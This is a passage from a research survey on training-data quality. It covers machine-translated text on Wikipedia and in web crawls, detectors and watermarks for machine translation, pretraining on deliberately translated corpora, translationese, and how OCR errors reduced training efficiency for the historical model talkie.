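Dataset builders often use Wikipedia as a standard for good text, as in CCNet's perplexity filter. This is reasonable for English but risky for small languages, as *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) points out. The paper cites earlier studies that found machine-translated and other unnatural text in some small editions, and native speakers could not always understand it.

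Tatariya and colleagues give the example of the Assamese article on Alexander Fleming, which is mostly a copy of the English one. They see this as a symptom of translation tools that leave whole sections mistranslated or untranslated. Copied English is easy to find in a language with its own script, but fluent mistranslation is much harder to find. They cite Jacob Judah's 2025 reporting on the problem and think it is difficult to deal with unless people who know the language read the articles.

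Translation software is now widespread on Wikipedia. *The AI Democratization Paradox* (Zhu and Walker, 2026) studies its deployment across more than 100 of the site's language communities. In March 2026, 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reported on a case centred on the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that wants to improve Wikipedia. Paid contributors had used AI to translate existing articles into other languages, and editors found that the translations had added errors. The editors adopted new policies and restricted several of the contributors.

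A machine-translation error on Wikipedia can spread further than one on an ordinary web page. It may enter a training set as part of a supposedly clean source, and a filter that uses Wikipedia as its model of good writing may favour other pages that resemble the faulty text.

### Known and suspected effects on models

Tatariya and colleagues tested whether cleaning Wikipedia changes the models trained on it. In every edition except English, they used three simple filters to remove characters from the wrong script, exact copies of articles, and near-copies. Together the filters removed 29% of articles and 12% of characters. Most of the removed articles were near-copies, many written by bots that fill in templates. In the edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, bots had written an estimated 99% of 6.1 million articles, and the near-copy filter removed 80%.

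The researchers then trained two very small models in each of 50 languages, one on the raw text and one on the filtered text, and tested how well each sorted sentences by topic. In most languages the scores differed by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Cebuano model improved by 12% with filtering. The model for Acehnese, an Indonesian language, scored 0.12 lower with filtering, probably because its Wikipedia had only 13,000 articles and the near-copy filter removed more than half of them. When the researchers instead adapted XLM-R, an existing multilingual model, filtering raised the Acehnese score by 0.08.

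The control models were trained on random selections of articles, each the same size as the corresponding filtered set. They did worse on average than the models trained on filtered articles, so the filters were removing the less useful articles. But most of the removed articles were templates and duplicates, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of machine translation. The models only classify text, so the experiment can't show whether training on bad translations makes a model write worse or invent facts.

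Kreutzer and colleagues provide weaker evidence. For 21 languages, they compared the share of correct lines in their audit with the scores of a translation model trained on similar data. The rank correlation was 0.44, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The scores correlated more strongly with the amount of data (0.66) and with the estimated amount of correct data (0.73). These figures suggest that bad data hurts, but "bad" here includes wrong languages and mismatched sentences as well as poor translations, and languages differ in many other ways.

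The evidence that machine translation distorts tests is clearer. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) replaced the human translations in a benchmark of Wikipedia sentences with translations by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Most of the translation systems tested then scored higher, and the ranking of systems could reverse, so a developer who used a contaminated benchmark could pick the wrong system.

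Thompson and colleagues warn that machine-translated text could make models less fluent and more prone to hallucination, but they did not train a model. Kreutzer and colleagues fear that mismatched sentence pairs, such as the one about the two prime ministers, could teach translation models to make up facts. Both concerns are reasonable, though neither paper traces an error in a model's output back to a machine-translated page. Experiments with deliberately translated text allow better-controlled comparisons, but their developers, unlike those using crawled pages, know which text is translated and can choose the translation software.

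### Watermarks in translations

Machine translation would be much easier to find if translation software marked its output. Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed a way to do this in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (2011). The software chooses between possible translations in a way that leaves a slight statistical pattern, which a reader wouldn't notice but a program can test for.

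Google's patent *Watermarking of structured results and watermark generation* outlines the method. A translation system can usually produce several versions of a sentence. A hash function converts each version into a string of ones and zeros that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The system then ranks the versions by their quality and by how easily their strings can be distinguished from random ones, and publishes the top-ranked one.

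A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose the system always has two equally good versions of a sentence, such as "The doctor gave Reid a prescription" and "The doctor wrote Reid a prescription", and the hash gives each version a 0 or a 1. The system publishes a version with a 1 unless both have a 0. Both have a 0 a quarter of the time, so about 75 of every 100 published sentences have a 1. In unmarked text the number would be about 50, and the chance of it reaching 75 is less than one in a million. A single sentence isn't enough to identify marked text, because half of all ordinary sentences also have a 1.

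Alternative translations of a sentence are rarely equally good, so a stronger watermark can mean a worse translation. Venugopal and colleagues designed their method to let developers balance watermark strength against quality, and to survive small edits. *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) gives some idea of how a newer technique affects quality. Its detectors scored at least 98 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed watermarks and false alarms. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one. The watermark did not lower BLEU scores from English to German, but lowered them by 3.9 points from French to English.

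Watermarks can help filter machine translations from a web crawl only if the translation system added them and whoever is filtering has the means to check for them. They can't identify the decades of unmarked translations already online.

### Detecting machine translation from the text alone

Without a watermark, a detector has to rely on the wording. *Automatic Discrimination of Human and Neural Machine Translation in Multilingual Scenarios* (2023) describes detectors that distinguish human translations from Google Translate and DeepL output, using news translated into English from seven languages. Earlier detectors did well, but mostly with a few languages, one kind of text and a small number of translation systems.

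*Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) uses a harder test. A detector must decide whether a person or a machine translated a passage in English, Spanish, Afrikaans or Swahili, without seeing the original. A web filter is in a similar position because it rarely has the original either.

The study compared two kinds of detector. The first was a large chat model given written instructions (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4). The second was a smaller multilingual model (mDeBERTa or XLM-R) trained on labelled examples.

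For English and Spanish, the training examples came from European Union legislation. Each language had 60,000 sentences translated by professionals and 60,000 translated by machines. The machine translations came from four open systems, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and the dedicated translation model NLLB-200. Each system translated 5,000 sentences from each of three source languages. The human and machine versions were translations of the same source sentences, so a detector couldn't tell them apart by topic.

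The English tests covered legislation, medical material from the World Health Organization and conversational text, with 600 human translations of each. The Spanish tests covered only legislation and medical material. For comparison, the four systems from training and the three chat models also translated the source sentences. For Afrikaans and Swahili, the researchers trained detectors on only 3,000 examples from FLORES+, a translation benchmark, and tested them on other FLORES+ examples and on conversational text. Those tests included only the four systems from training.

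The tests contain far more machine translation than human translation, so a detector could get a high score by labeling everything as machine-made. Yemanberhan and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of machine translations identified correctly and the share of human translations identified correctly. Random guessing gives 0.5.

#### Chat models with instructions

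The chat models did badly in English. On legislation, they correctly identified 16% to 23% of the machine translations and 68% to 74% of the human ones. This gives balanced accuracies of 0.42 to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Claude, the best of the three here, labeled 26% of the human translations and 23% of the machine translations as machine-made.

In Spanish, the models identified 56% to 60% of the machine translations. Adding six labelled examples to the instructions lowered this to between 25% and 41%, and did not reliably help in other languages. The models had produced some of the test translations themselves, which makes it a little more striking that they missed so many. They date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

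#### Trained detectors, sentences and chunks

Yemanberhan and colleagues trained and tested the smaller detectors in two ways, on single sentences and on chunks of up to 300 tokens, typically two to five consecutive sentences. The table gives the balanced accuracies.

| Test | mDeBERTa, sentences | mDeBERTa, chunks | XLM-R, sentences | XLM-R, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English legislation | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
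| English medical | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| English conversation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Spanish legislation | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Spanish medical | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Afrikaans benchmark | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Afrikaans conversation | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Swahili benchmark | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Swahili conversation | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

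The detectors often could not identify machine translation from a single sentence. On English medical text, both were close to guessing and wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the human translations. They did better with longer chunks in 17 of the 18 comparisons; the exception was XLM-R on English legislation. Longer passages contain more evidence, and some signs of machine translation may appear only across sentences.

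The high Afrikaans scores of 0.94 and 0.97 come from an easier test, in which every machine translation was produced by a system whose output the detector had trained on, so they don't show that the problem is solved. The paper describes its scores as averages of three training runs in one place and as the result of a single run in another, so small differences between scores deserve little weight.

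#### Unfamiliar systems and better translations

New translation systems keep appearing, so a useful detector must work on systems it wasn't trained on. In every English and Spanish test, detectors identified a smaller share of translations by the three unseen chat models than by the four systems used in training. The gap was 9 to 11 percentage points with sentences and 6 to 12 with chunks, so longer passages raised most scores but did little to narrow the gap. On English legislation, mDeBERTa with chunks identified 94% of translations by the training systems and 85% by the unseen ones.

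It is hard to know how much of this gap comes from unfamiliarity. The three chat models are much larger than the four open systems and probably translate better, and better translations may be harder to detect whichever system produces them.

Yemanberhan and colleagues scored the quality of each machine translation with COMET, a metric related to CometQE that also uses a human reference translation. They then divided the translations into low, medium and high quality and calculated the share of each group that each detector identified.

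| Detector | Low quality | Medium quality | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with six examples | 46% | 25% | 17% |
| mDeBERTa, sentences | 73% | 74% | 76% |
| XLM-R, sentences | 70% | 69% | 74% |
| mDeBERTa, chunks | 88% | 74% | 55% |
| XLM-R, chunks | 82% | 80% | 83% |

The other two chat models' results were almost identical to Claude's. They seem to rely on mistakes and to classify anything that reads well as human-written. XLM-R and the sentence version of mDeBERTa caught good and bad translations about equally often, so they must rely on something other than quality, perhaps style. The chunk version of mDeBERTa depended heavily on translation quality, which is a concern because it was the best detector on English legislation. The figures pool several languages and kinds of text, so differences between these could explain part of the pattern.

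A detector that misses mostly good translations is good enough for filtering out translation errors, but not for producing text with no machine translation in it.

### What the best legislative result would mean for a filter

The figures below are this report's rough estimate of what a filter would do to a training set, calculated from the study's recalls. Yemanberhan and colleagues did not filter a web crawl themselves.

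On English legislation, mDeBERTa with chunks had a balanced accuracy of 0.80 and identified 90% of the machine translations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls, so the recall on human translations should be

2 × 0.80 − 0.90 = 0.70

The inferred figure is close to the 0.714 in the paper's appendix. This means the filter would wrongly remove about 30% of the human translations.

The outcome for 1,000 translated sentences depends greatly on how many of them are machine translations. This assumes the sentences come in chunks of similar size, so that counting sentences gives the same proportions as counting chunks.

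| Machine translations in the 1,000 | Removed: machine | Removed: human | Kept: machine | Kept: human | Machine share of what is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 270 | 10 | 630 | 1.6% |
| 500 | 450 | 150 | 50 | 350 | 12.5% |
| 900 | 810 | 30 | 90 | 70 | 56% |

With an even split, a quarter of the 600 sentences the filter removes are human translations. If machine translation is rare, the filter removes three human translations for every machine translation. If machine translation is very common, as it may be in some small languages, it still makes up more than half of what remains. This last estimate is optimistic because it uses the result for English legislation, and the Swahili detectors with chunks mostly did worse.

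A developer could lose less human text by removing only passages that the detector scores as very likely to be machine-translated, but this would keep more machine translation. The paper reports results at a single setting, so it doesn't show how large both effects would be. The recall on human text is also uncertain by several percentage points, since 600 sentences make only 120 to 300 chunks of two to five sentences.

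A bigger difference between the study and a real filter is that all of the study's human text was translated. Most text in a web crawl was originally written in the language it appears in, and the detectors were not trained or tested on such text. Translators tend to carry over some of the structure of the original, so text by native writers may look less like machine translation and cause fewer false alarms. Forum posts and dialect could instead cause more, because they are very different from European legislation. The human translations may also be partly machine-made, since some translators start from a machine's draft, and Yemanberhan and colleagues could not rule this out.

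Thompson and colleagues suggest another method, filtering out text that exists in many languages. This doesn't depend on how natural the text sounds, so better translation software wouldn't defeat it. But a simple rule like this would also remove the English originals and the professional translations of European law, and it would miss pages machine-translated into only one language.

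## Pretraining on text translated by machine on purpose

A filter that removes machine translation also removes a lot of human text, so developers need to know how much harm the translations do. The strongest evidence that they need not harm a model comes from developers who translate their training text on purpose. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a corpus that was about 93% machine translation. In nine languages, it matched or outperformed several well-known models on average.

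### A model trained mostly on translations

Wang and colleagues took a random sample of about 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English web pages chosen for their educational value, and translated it into Arabic, French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Welsh. They used NLLB-200-1.3B, a fairly small translation model, to see how rough the translations could be. The model translated each sentence without the rest of the page as context, and a program then put the sentences back in order.

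The resulting corpus has 1.7 trillion tokens but less distinct content than that figure suggests, because it contains the same set of about 97 million documents in each of ten languages. The Arabic version has 311 billion tokens and the English version 115 billion, mostly because the tokeniser splits Arabic into smaller pieces.

The researchers trained TransWebLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 1.5 trillion of these tokens. They compared it with other models on multiple-choice tests of science, common sense and language understanding. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

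| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Nine non-English languages | Arabic | French | Swahili | Welsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransWebLLM | 1.3 billion | 1.5 trillion | 43.8 | 39.3 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 38.7 |
| Gemma | 2.6 billion | 2 trillion | 43.8 | 37.3 | 49.8 | 40.2 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 42.3 | 37.4 | 48.7 | 38.0 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.3 billion | 9 trillion | 40.4 | 34.8 | 44.1 | 38.3 | 31.8 |
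| BLOOM | 1.1 billion | 0.4 trillion | 37.5 | 35.0 | 41.8 | 37.1 | 31.6 |

TransWebLLM did best in Swahili and Welsh, where it also beat models built for those languages. In French, which has plenty of good native text, Gemma and Qwen2.5 did better. According to the paper's abstract, TransWebLLM used an order of magnitude less data than its rivals, which is true of Qwen2.5 but not of Gemma.

All these scores are low. Guessing on the Arabic tests would give about 33%, so even the best models were only a few points above chance. On Global-MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, TransWebLLM averaged 25.7%, no better than guessing, while Gemma scored 34.3% and Qwen2.5 47.3%. Translation probably hasn't caused TransWebLLM's low score, because the model did just as badly in English, where its training text was original. Its average rose to 32.3% after further training on a mixture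 that included native web text, multiple-choice questions, code and instructions.

### Good source text and adequate translation

Wang and colleagues suggest that good source text keeps most of its useful content even when the translation is imperfect. Suppose an English page explains in twenty sentences how antibiotics work, and the Welsh translation gets one sentence wrong and makes several others clumsy. The rest still connect the Welsh words for infection, bacteria and dose correctly. Without translations, a Welsh model may have only a small amount of native text to train on, some of it menus and boilerplate.

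Machine translation can supply far more text in a language than web crawls do. Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages for *MultiSynt/MT*. Their Maltese corpus is 182 times the size of the Maltese part of HPLT 3.0, one of the largest open collections of multilingual web text, and their Irish corpus is 153 times the size of the Irish part.

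If this explanation is right, a better translator should make little difference once the translations are adequate. Two experiments support this, at least for multiple-choice tests. Wang and colleagues translated 64 billion tokens into French, German and Spanish with Mistral 7B, a general language model that worked on longer passages, and compared the result with NLLB's sentence-by-sentence translations of the same pages. Models trained on the Mistral translations averaged 46.7%, compared with 47.2% for those trained on NLLB's.

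Idahl and colleagues compared three translation systems. Readers had rated a large one well above the smallest in all seven languages they checked, but Swedish models trained on the three sets of translations had almost identical benchmark scores.

The effect of source quality is harder to isolate. Idahl and colleagues trained models with 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of either translated text or HPLT 2.0, which comes from web crawls in the original languages. Across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the translated-text model reached the HPLT model's final score after 28 billion tokens and finished about 15% higher in relative terms.

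But the English source had passed a much stricter quality filter than the native text, and Idahl and colleagues point out that this difference could account for the entire gain. They did not run a comparison with native text filtered equally strictly, so the result isn't evidence that translating a text improves it. It is still useful to developers working in a small language, because such a strict filter might leave too little native text to train on.

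### Native and translated text at similar sizes

An earlier study kept the sources more alike. For *Do Not Worry if You Do Not Have Data*, Doshi, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024) collected English, Hindi and Gujarati web pages with one procedure, then trained small models on either the original pages or translations from another of the languages. The Hindi and Gujarati translations came from English, and the English ones in the table came from Hindi. The models had 85 million parameters, or 28 million for Gujarati. After training on each task, they averaged the following scores on tests of language understanding:

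| Pretraining text | Hindi | Gujarati | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 77.6 | 80.0 | 76.9 |
| Translated, unfiltered | 74.3 | 77.7 | 71.8 |
| Translated, filtered | 76.6 | 79.6 | 74.6 |
| Translated and filtered, then some native | 77.5 | 80.2 | 75.8 |

When the sources were of similar quality, models trained on unfiltered translations did worse than models trained on native text in all three languages. Filtering the translations closed more than half of the gap in every language. The filter was a 28-million-parameter model, trained on native text, that scored each translated document by its perplexity. The gain probably came from removing garbled text rather than fluent mistranslations.

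The models in the last row were also trained on native text equal to 10% of the original training. With this addition, the Hindi and Gujarati models performed as well as those trained on native text alone. Some of the improvement may be due to the extra training itself, because Doshi and colleagues did not run a control with 10% more translated text.

Translations from some languages did much more damage than others. Smaller English models trained on filtered translations from Hindi plus the extra native text averaged 70.3, close to the 70.9 from native English. With the same filtering and extra text, translations from Gujarati gave only 62.3. Doshi and colleagues suggest that the translation system was worse at translating from Gujarati, or that Hindi web pages carry over to English better because they often mix in English.

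Velasco and Roque (2025) tried larger models, with up to 774 million parameters, in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*. They translated English into Indonesian and Tamil and tested the models on native-language material. These are the scores of the largest Indonesian models:

| Pretraining text | Sentiment | Inference | Toxicity | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 37.1 | 41.0 | not tested |
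| 2.9 billion translated tokens | 62.6 | 61.6 | 45.2 | 49.7 |
| The same, then 1 billion native tokens | 63.7 | 61.4 | 48.3 | 54.5 |
| 4.3 billion native tokens | 63.7 | 56.6 | 54.7 | 57.4 |

The model pretrained on translated text did about as well as the one pretrained on native text at judging whether a review is positive, and better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. It was much worse at recognising toxic language, where insults and taboos depend on the culture. It did no better than guessing on the grammar test, in which the model chooses between a correct sentence and a faulty one.

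The native-text model had an advantage because it was trained on about 50% more tokens than the translated-text model. But the researchers used machine-translated examples to prepare all the models for the first three tasks, which could have favoured the models pretrained on translations.

Velasco and Roque found that models trained first on translations and then on a limited amount of native text predicted new native text better than models trained only on the same native text. In Tamil, a model trained on translated text and then on 2.5 billion native tokens even did better than one trained on 5 billion native tokens alone. Translated text was therefore useful for supplementing scarce native text, even where it could not replace it well.

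They also tried simplifying the English before translating it, since simpler sentences should be easier to translate. Models trained on the resulting translations were worse at predicting native text, probably because simplification removed some of the variety in vocabulary and sentence structure, a loss that can outweigh the benefit of easier translation.

German is a harder test because it already has large, carefully filtered native collections. For *KletterMix*, Kraus, Härle and colleagues (2026) translated a high-quality English training mixture into German and trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on 12 billion tokens of each collection. Models trained on the translated text averaged 38.7% on four tests, against 38.3% and 36.8% for those trained on two native collections. With standard errors of about 1.4 points, the averages are nearly tied. The models trained on translated text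 led clearly on HellaSwag, the test of everyday continuations, with 34.4% against 31.5% for the better native collection.

Keeping only translations with high predicted quality raised the average to 40.2%. Most of that gain came from a test of physical common sense with only 100 questions, where the score rose from 65 to 70. The quality predictor was also given only the German text, so it couldn't check whether a translation matched its source. This is fairly weak evidence for filtering, and Doshi and colleagues provide stronger evidence.

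Kraus and colleagues also gave a 7-billion-parameter model a final stretch of training in which translated German made up between 0% and 20% of the text. Going from 0% to 20% raised the German average from 45.4% to 49.9% and barely changed the English average. The rest of the text was English, so this is evidence that translated German is better than no German, but the experiment didn't compare translated German with native German.

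### Tests that are themselves translations

Most of the tests on which models pretrained on translated text do well were originally written in English. In the main comparison by Wang and colleagues, all the Arabic, Indonesian and Italian tests were translated from English. A translated question about an American school science topic may resemble translated American web pages more than text an Indonesian would write, in both wording and subject.

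Idahl and colleagues looked for this kind of resemblance by using a method like LASER's to find the training documents closest in meaning to each test question. On most tests, more of the closest documents came from the translated corpus than from the native one. This is a good reason to look at tests written by native speakers, though it doesn't prove that the resemblance raised the scores.

Pretraining on translated text looks much worse on those tests. COPAL-ID is a set of two-choice questions about everyday causes and effects that Indonesians wrote from scratch, with local customs in mind. TransWebLLM scored 48.8%, slightly below chance and below every model Wang and colleagues compared it with, although it had beaten several of them on the translated Indonesian tests. Sailor2, a model built for South-East Asian languages, scored 62.6%.

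TransWebLLM also scored lowest in French grammar and vocabulary, averaging 65.1%. Llama 3.2 scored 76.1%, and CroissantLLM, a French and English model, scored 79.0%.

Wang and colleagues then continued training on 90 billion tokens, half of them from ordinary web pages in the ten languages. The Indonesian score rose to 57.6% and the French score to 74.8%. The web pages made up less than 3% of all the training text, or about 4.5 billion tokens per language. The researchers did not run a control that added only translated text, but 6% more training of the same kind seems unlikely to have produced such large gains. A small amount of native text apparently helped a lot, though the model still did not match the specialists.

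Idahl and colleagues found a similar split within Norwegian. Throughout training, models trained on native text were better at completing idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster. On Norwegian adaptations of two English tests, the models trained on translations were ahead by the later stages. Translated English pages can give a model fluent Norwegian text about chemistry, but little about Norwegian television or local politics.

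*WAON* (2025) compares native Japanese captions with captions translated into Japanese for training models that match images with text. With 10 million captions in each set and the same filtering, the native captions gave better results on two tests of Japanese culture, though the images also differed. The Japanese things being tested appeared 5 to 12 times as often in the native captions. Better translation would not close that gap, because the foreign pages rarely mention those things.

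### Fluency and translationese

Multiple-choice tests reveal little about how well a model writes, so Idahl and colleagues had models continue 100 sentence openings in each of five languages and used another language model, DeepSeek V3.1, to judge which continuations were more fluent. The models trained on better translations won more often, so the quality of the translator affected the model's writing, although the benchmarks had not shown this. All the models trained on translated text did at least as well as the one trained on native text.

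Human readers judged the translated-text models less favourably than the automatic judge did. In blind comparisons, they preferred the native-text models more often in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, and the translated-text models only in Bokmål, the more common written form of Norwegian. Half of the 482 judgments were in Swedish and only 20 were in Spanish, so the result for any one language could easily change. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to rely on the automatic judge alone.

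One possible cause is translationese, the traits that distinguish translated text from text originally written in a language. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) separates the general effects of translation from interference, the traces of a particular source language. For example, a translation from German may keep a German word order that is grammatical but unusual in English. These traits can remain after a person edits the machine's output.

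A language model learns to predict whatever is common in its training text, so it should pick up these patterns too. Kunz (2026) tested this in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* by training small English models on translations from 24 languages, all made by the same system. Kunz also trained a model on the same amount of native English.

With a gigabyte of training text, the native model had a perplexity of 15.3 on ordinary English web pages, while the others had perplexities of 21 to 26. Some of that gap is unfair, because the test pages came from the same collection as the native training text. But the native model also did better on textbook, travel and news text from another source. On pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, it chose correctly 75.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% to 74.4% for the others. (These ranges leave out five languages that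 had less than a gigabyte of text.)

The source language had a recognisable effect on the models. When two source languages had similar grammar, the models trained on translations from them were better at predicting each other's training text, which is why Kunz writes of "dialects" of translationese. The correlation between grammatical similarity and perplexity was weak (about −0.23), but random translation mistakes alone would not produce it. Models also scored better on the sentence pairs when the source language was closer to English in grammar (a correlation of 0.61). Translation quality did not predict those scores, though better translations did go with lower perplexity.

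The texts in different languages covered different subjects, and Kunz could not fully separate the effect of subject matter from the effect of translation. Texts translated from Telugu, Kannada and Tamil, for instance, may share names and local topics as well as grammar. The models had only 125 million parameters, so the size of the effect in a large model is unknown.

### Accidental translations in a crawl

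Deliberate translation should work mainly because it starts with good text, whereas the machine translations that crawls pick up by accident often don't. Many of the widely translated sentences that Thompson and colleagues traced came from low-effort advice articles, and translating such an article into Welsh adds Welsh words but not much content.

A model can learn something useful from poor translations, though it may also learn bad grammar from them. The system that Velasco and Roque used for Tamil had a BLEU score of only 4.6, against 38.7 for Indonesian. BLEU scores tend to be low for languages like Tamil, which pack a lot of grammar into each word, but these translations were almost certainly rough. The largest Tamil model trained on them still scored higher than its counterpart trained on native text at judging sentiment (90.6% to 86.2%), but lower on grammar (62.8% to 70.9%).

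The experiments are fairly reassuring for English, where translations are probably a small part of the crawl. Models trained almost entirely on translations made up much of their shortfall in performance with a small amount of native text, so a model trained mainly on native English is unlikely to lose much general ability if a few per cent of its training text is translated.

Small languages are worse off because native text is scarce, and a developer who doesn't know which pages are translated can't train on them first and save the native text for last. The crawls that supply the "native" text in these experiments may also contain unlabelled machine translation, which would make the measured difference between native and translated text too small.

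The experiments also provide almost no evidence about whether models learn particular false statements from translated text. Their scores are averages over hundreds or thousands of questions, and none of the researchers checked whether a model repeated an error from a translated page. A model could learn from a mistranslated page that the doctor gave Reid an order without its score changing on any of these tests.

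## The talkie model: what OCR errors cost in training

Developers who train on old books and newspapers mostly have to take whatever OCR text exists, whereas those who translate their own training text can choose good sources and a decent translator. OCR errors can waste a large part of the computing power developers use for training. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues reported that conventional OCR text gave 30% of the learning efficiency of human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

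They ran the comparison while building talkie, a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. A model with no knowledge of later decades is useful for research because it can't have memorised the answers to questions about them. For example, the team measured how well talkie predicts descriptions of events after 1930, and tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write short Python programs after seeing a few examples.

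### Three versions of the same texts

To measure how OCR errors affect training, Levine and colleagues trained models on three versions of the same texts: human transcriptions, raw OCR, and OCR cleaned with regular expressions (search-and-replace patterns). They averaged the results over 63 tests and set human transcription at 100%. On that scale, raw OCR scored 30% and cleaned OCR scored 68%.

All three versions had the same subject matter, style and period, so these can't explain the gap. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about OCR errors than a comparison between two different corpora.

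The team's sample of OCR text from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* shows that cleaning can repair only some errors. In the phrase "clothing of a l^^ely e^merald ^reen", a pattern that deletes carets would restore "emerald" but leave "lely" and "reen". Later in the passage, Baum's Scarecrow remarks that everything here is green, while in the country of the Munchkins the favourite colour was blue. The OCR version has "everytliinff is ere, while inthe country of the Mui" and then skips to the end of the sentence. The word "blue" is missing, and no search pattern could recover it from the remaining text.

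### How much extra compute the errors cost

Beside the chart of results, Levine and colleagues call their measure learning efficiency, but in the main text they write that models trained on OCR text achieve 30% of the performance for a given amount of compute. These are different quantities, and they define neither with a formula.

If the 30% figure is a ratio of compute, a model trained on raw OCR text performs as well as one trained on human transcriptions using 30% as much compute. Training on raw OCR text would then take about 3.3 times as much compute (1/0.30) to reach the same performance.

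If the figure is a ratio of scores, the extra compute could be far larger, because test scores usually rise slowly as compute grows. Suppose scores stay at chance until compute reaches one unit, and each tenfold increase after that adds 10 points. With 100 units, a model trained on human transcriptions scores 20 points above chance. A model trained on raw OCR gets 30% of that, or 6 points, which the model trained on transcriptions would reach with only about 4 units. If the OCR model's scores start rising later but then follow the same curve, it needs about 25 times as much compute to match the other model.

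| Training text | Reported figure | Compute to match human transcription, if a ratio of compute | The same, if a ratio of scores on the invented curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw OCR | 30% | 3.3 times | 25 times |
| Cleaned OCR | 68% | 1.5 times | 4.4 times |

A ratio of compute seems the more likely meaning because it fits the word "efficiency". A ratio of plain accuracies would also give implausible results on multiple-choice tests. If the clean model scored 50% on questions with four options, the raw OCR model would score 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing. But a ratio of points above chance would avoid this problem, so the meaning remains uncertain.

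Training a model of the same size with more compute also requires more text. On the compute reading, matching 260 billion tokens of human transcription would take about 870 billion tokens of raw OCR, or 380 billion of cleaned OCR. The talkie team estimates that it could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, but most developers have much less and would have to reuse it. The model in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) went through its 54-billion-token corpus about 2.6 times in training.

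### What the team has not published

The result comes from a project announcement that leaves out most of what another team would need to repeat the experiment. Levine and colleagues don't identify the texts, the OCR systems, the cleaning patterns or the 63 tests. They also don't give the models' size, the amount of training or a margin of error. If the 30% is an average of 63 separate ratios, a few tests on which even the clean model barely improved could have shifted it a lot.

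The most important missing number is the OCR error rate. Without it, a developer whose text has 3% of its characters wrong can't tell whether to expect a similar loss. The badly damaged Oz sample doesn't show the usual error rate, because the team offers it as an example of a messy transcription, not a typical one.

The announcement promised more detail in the coming months. In late May 2026, talkie's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had three models and no datasets. In September, Levine and colleagues still wrote that a larger model was due that summer and that a new OCR system for historical text was under development. No technical report, larger model or OCR system seems to have followed.

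### The twin trained on web text

The team also built a "modern twin" of talkie with the same architecture and training compute, but trained it on FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. The twin did better on average. Leaving out questions that would be anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models scored similarly on core language understanding and numeracy.

The two training sets differ in far more than transcription, so this gap doesn't isolate the damage from OCR errors. A web crawl covers different subjects from a library of old books, which can affect scores even on questions that someone in 1930 could have understood. Levine and colleagues suspect that OCR errors and subject matter both contribute to the gap.

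Two models can get similar scores on some tests even if one trains much less efficiently. On the invented curve above, a model that needs 1.5 times as much compute to reach a given score trails by less than 2 points at equal compute.

In Luo and colleagues' own tests, talkie scored 55.8% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters, scored 50.8%, and Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model with under a third as many, scored 77.4%. Differences in subject matter and amount of training affect these scores too, so they don't show how much better talkie would be with perfect transcriptions.

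### Earlier experiments with OCR text

Four years before talkie, Todorov and Colavizza trained models from scratch on paired versions of the same texts, one machine-read and one corrected (*An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models*, 2022). The texts came from two OCR correction competitions.

| Language | Characters in the corrected text | Character error rate | Word error rate |
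|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.7 million | 28.6% | 53.6% |
| English | 6.6 million | 7.5% | 14.6% |
| French | 10.6 million | 6.4% | 19.3% |
| German | 15.9 million | 24.0% | 81.3% |

The German error rates come from only 17% of the documents, because the two versions of the rest did not line up exactly.

For each language, the researchers trained six kinds of model on both versions. Four were fairly simple methods that give each word a vector based on the words that appear near it. The other two, BERT and ALBERT, were transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. The researchers then measured what share of each word's nearest neighbours, the words with the most similar vectors, were the same in both versions of a model. If five of the ten words closest to "doctor" in the clean model are also among the ten closest in the OCR model, the overlap for "doctor" is 0.5.

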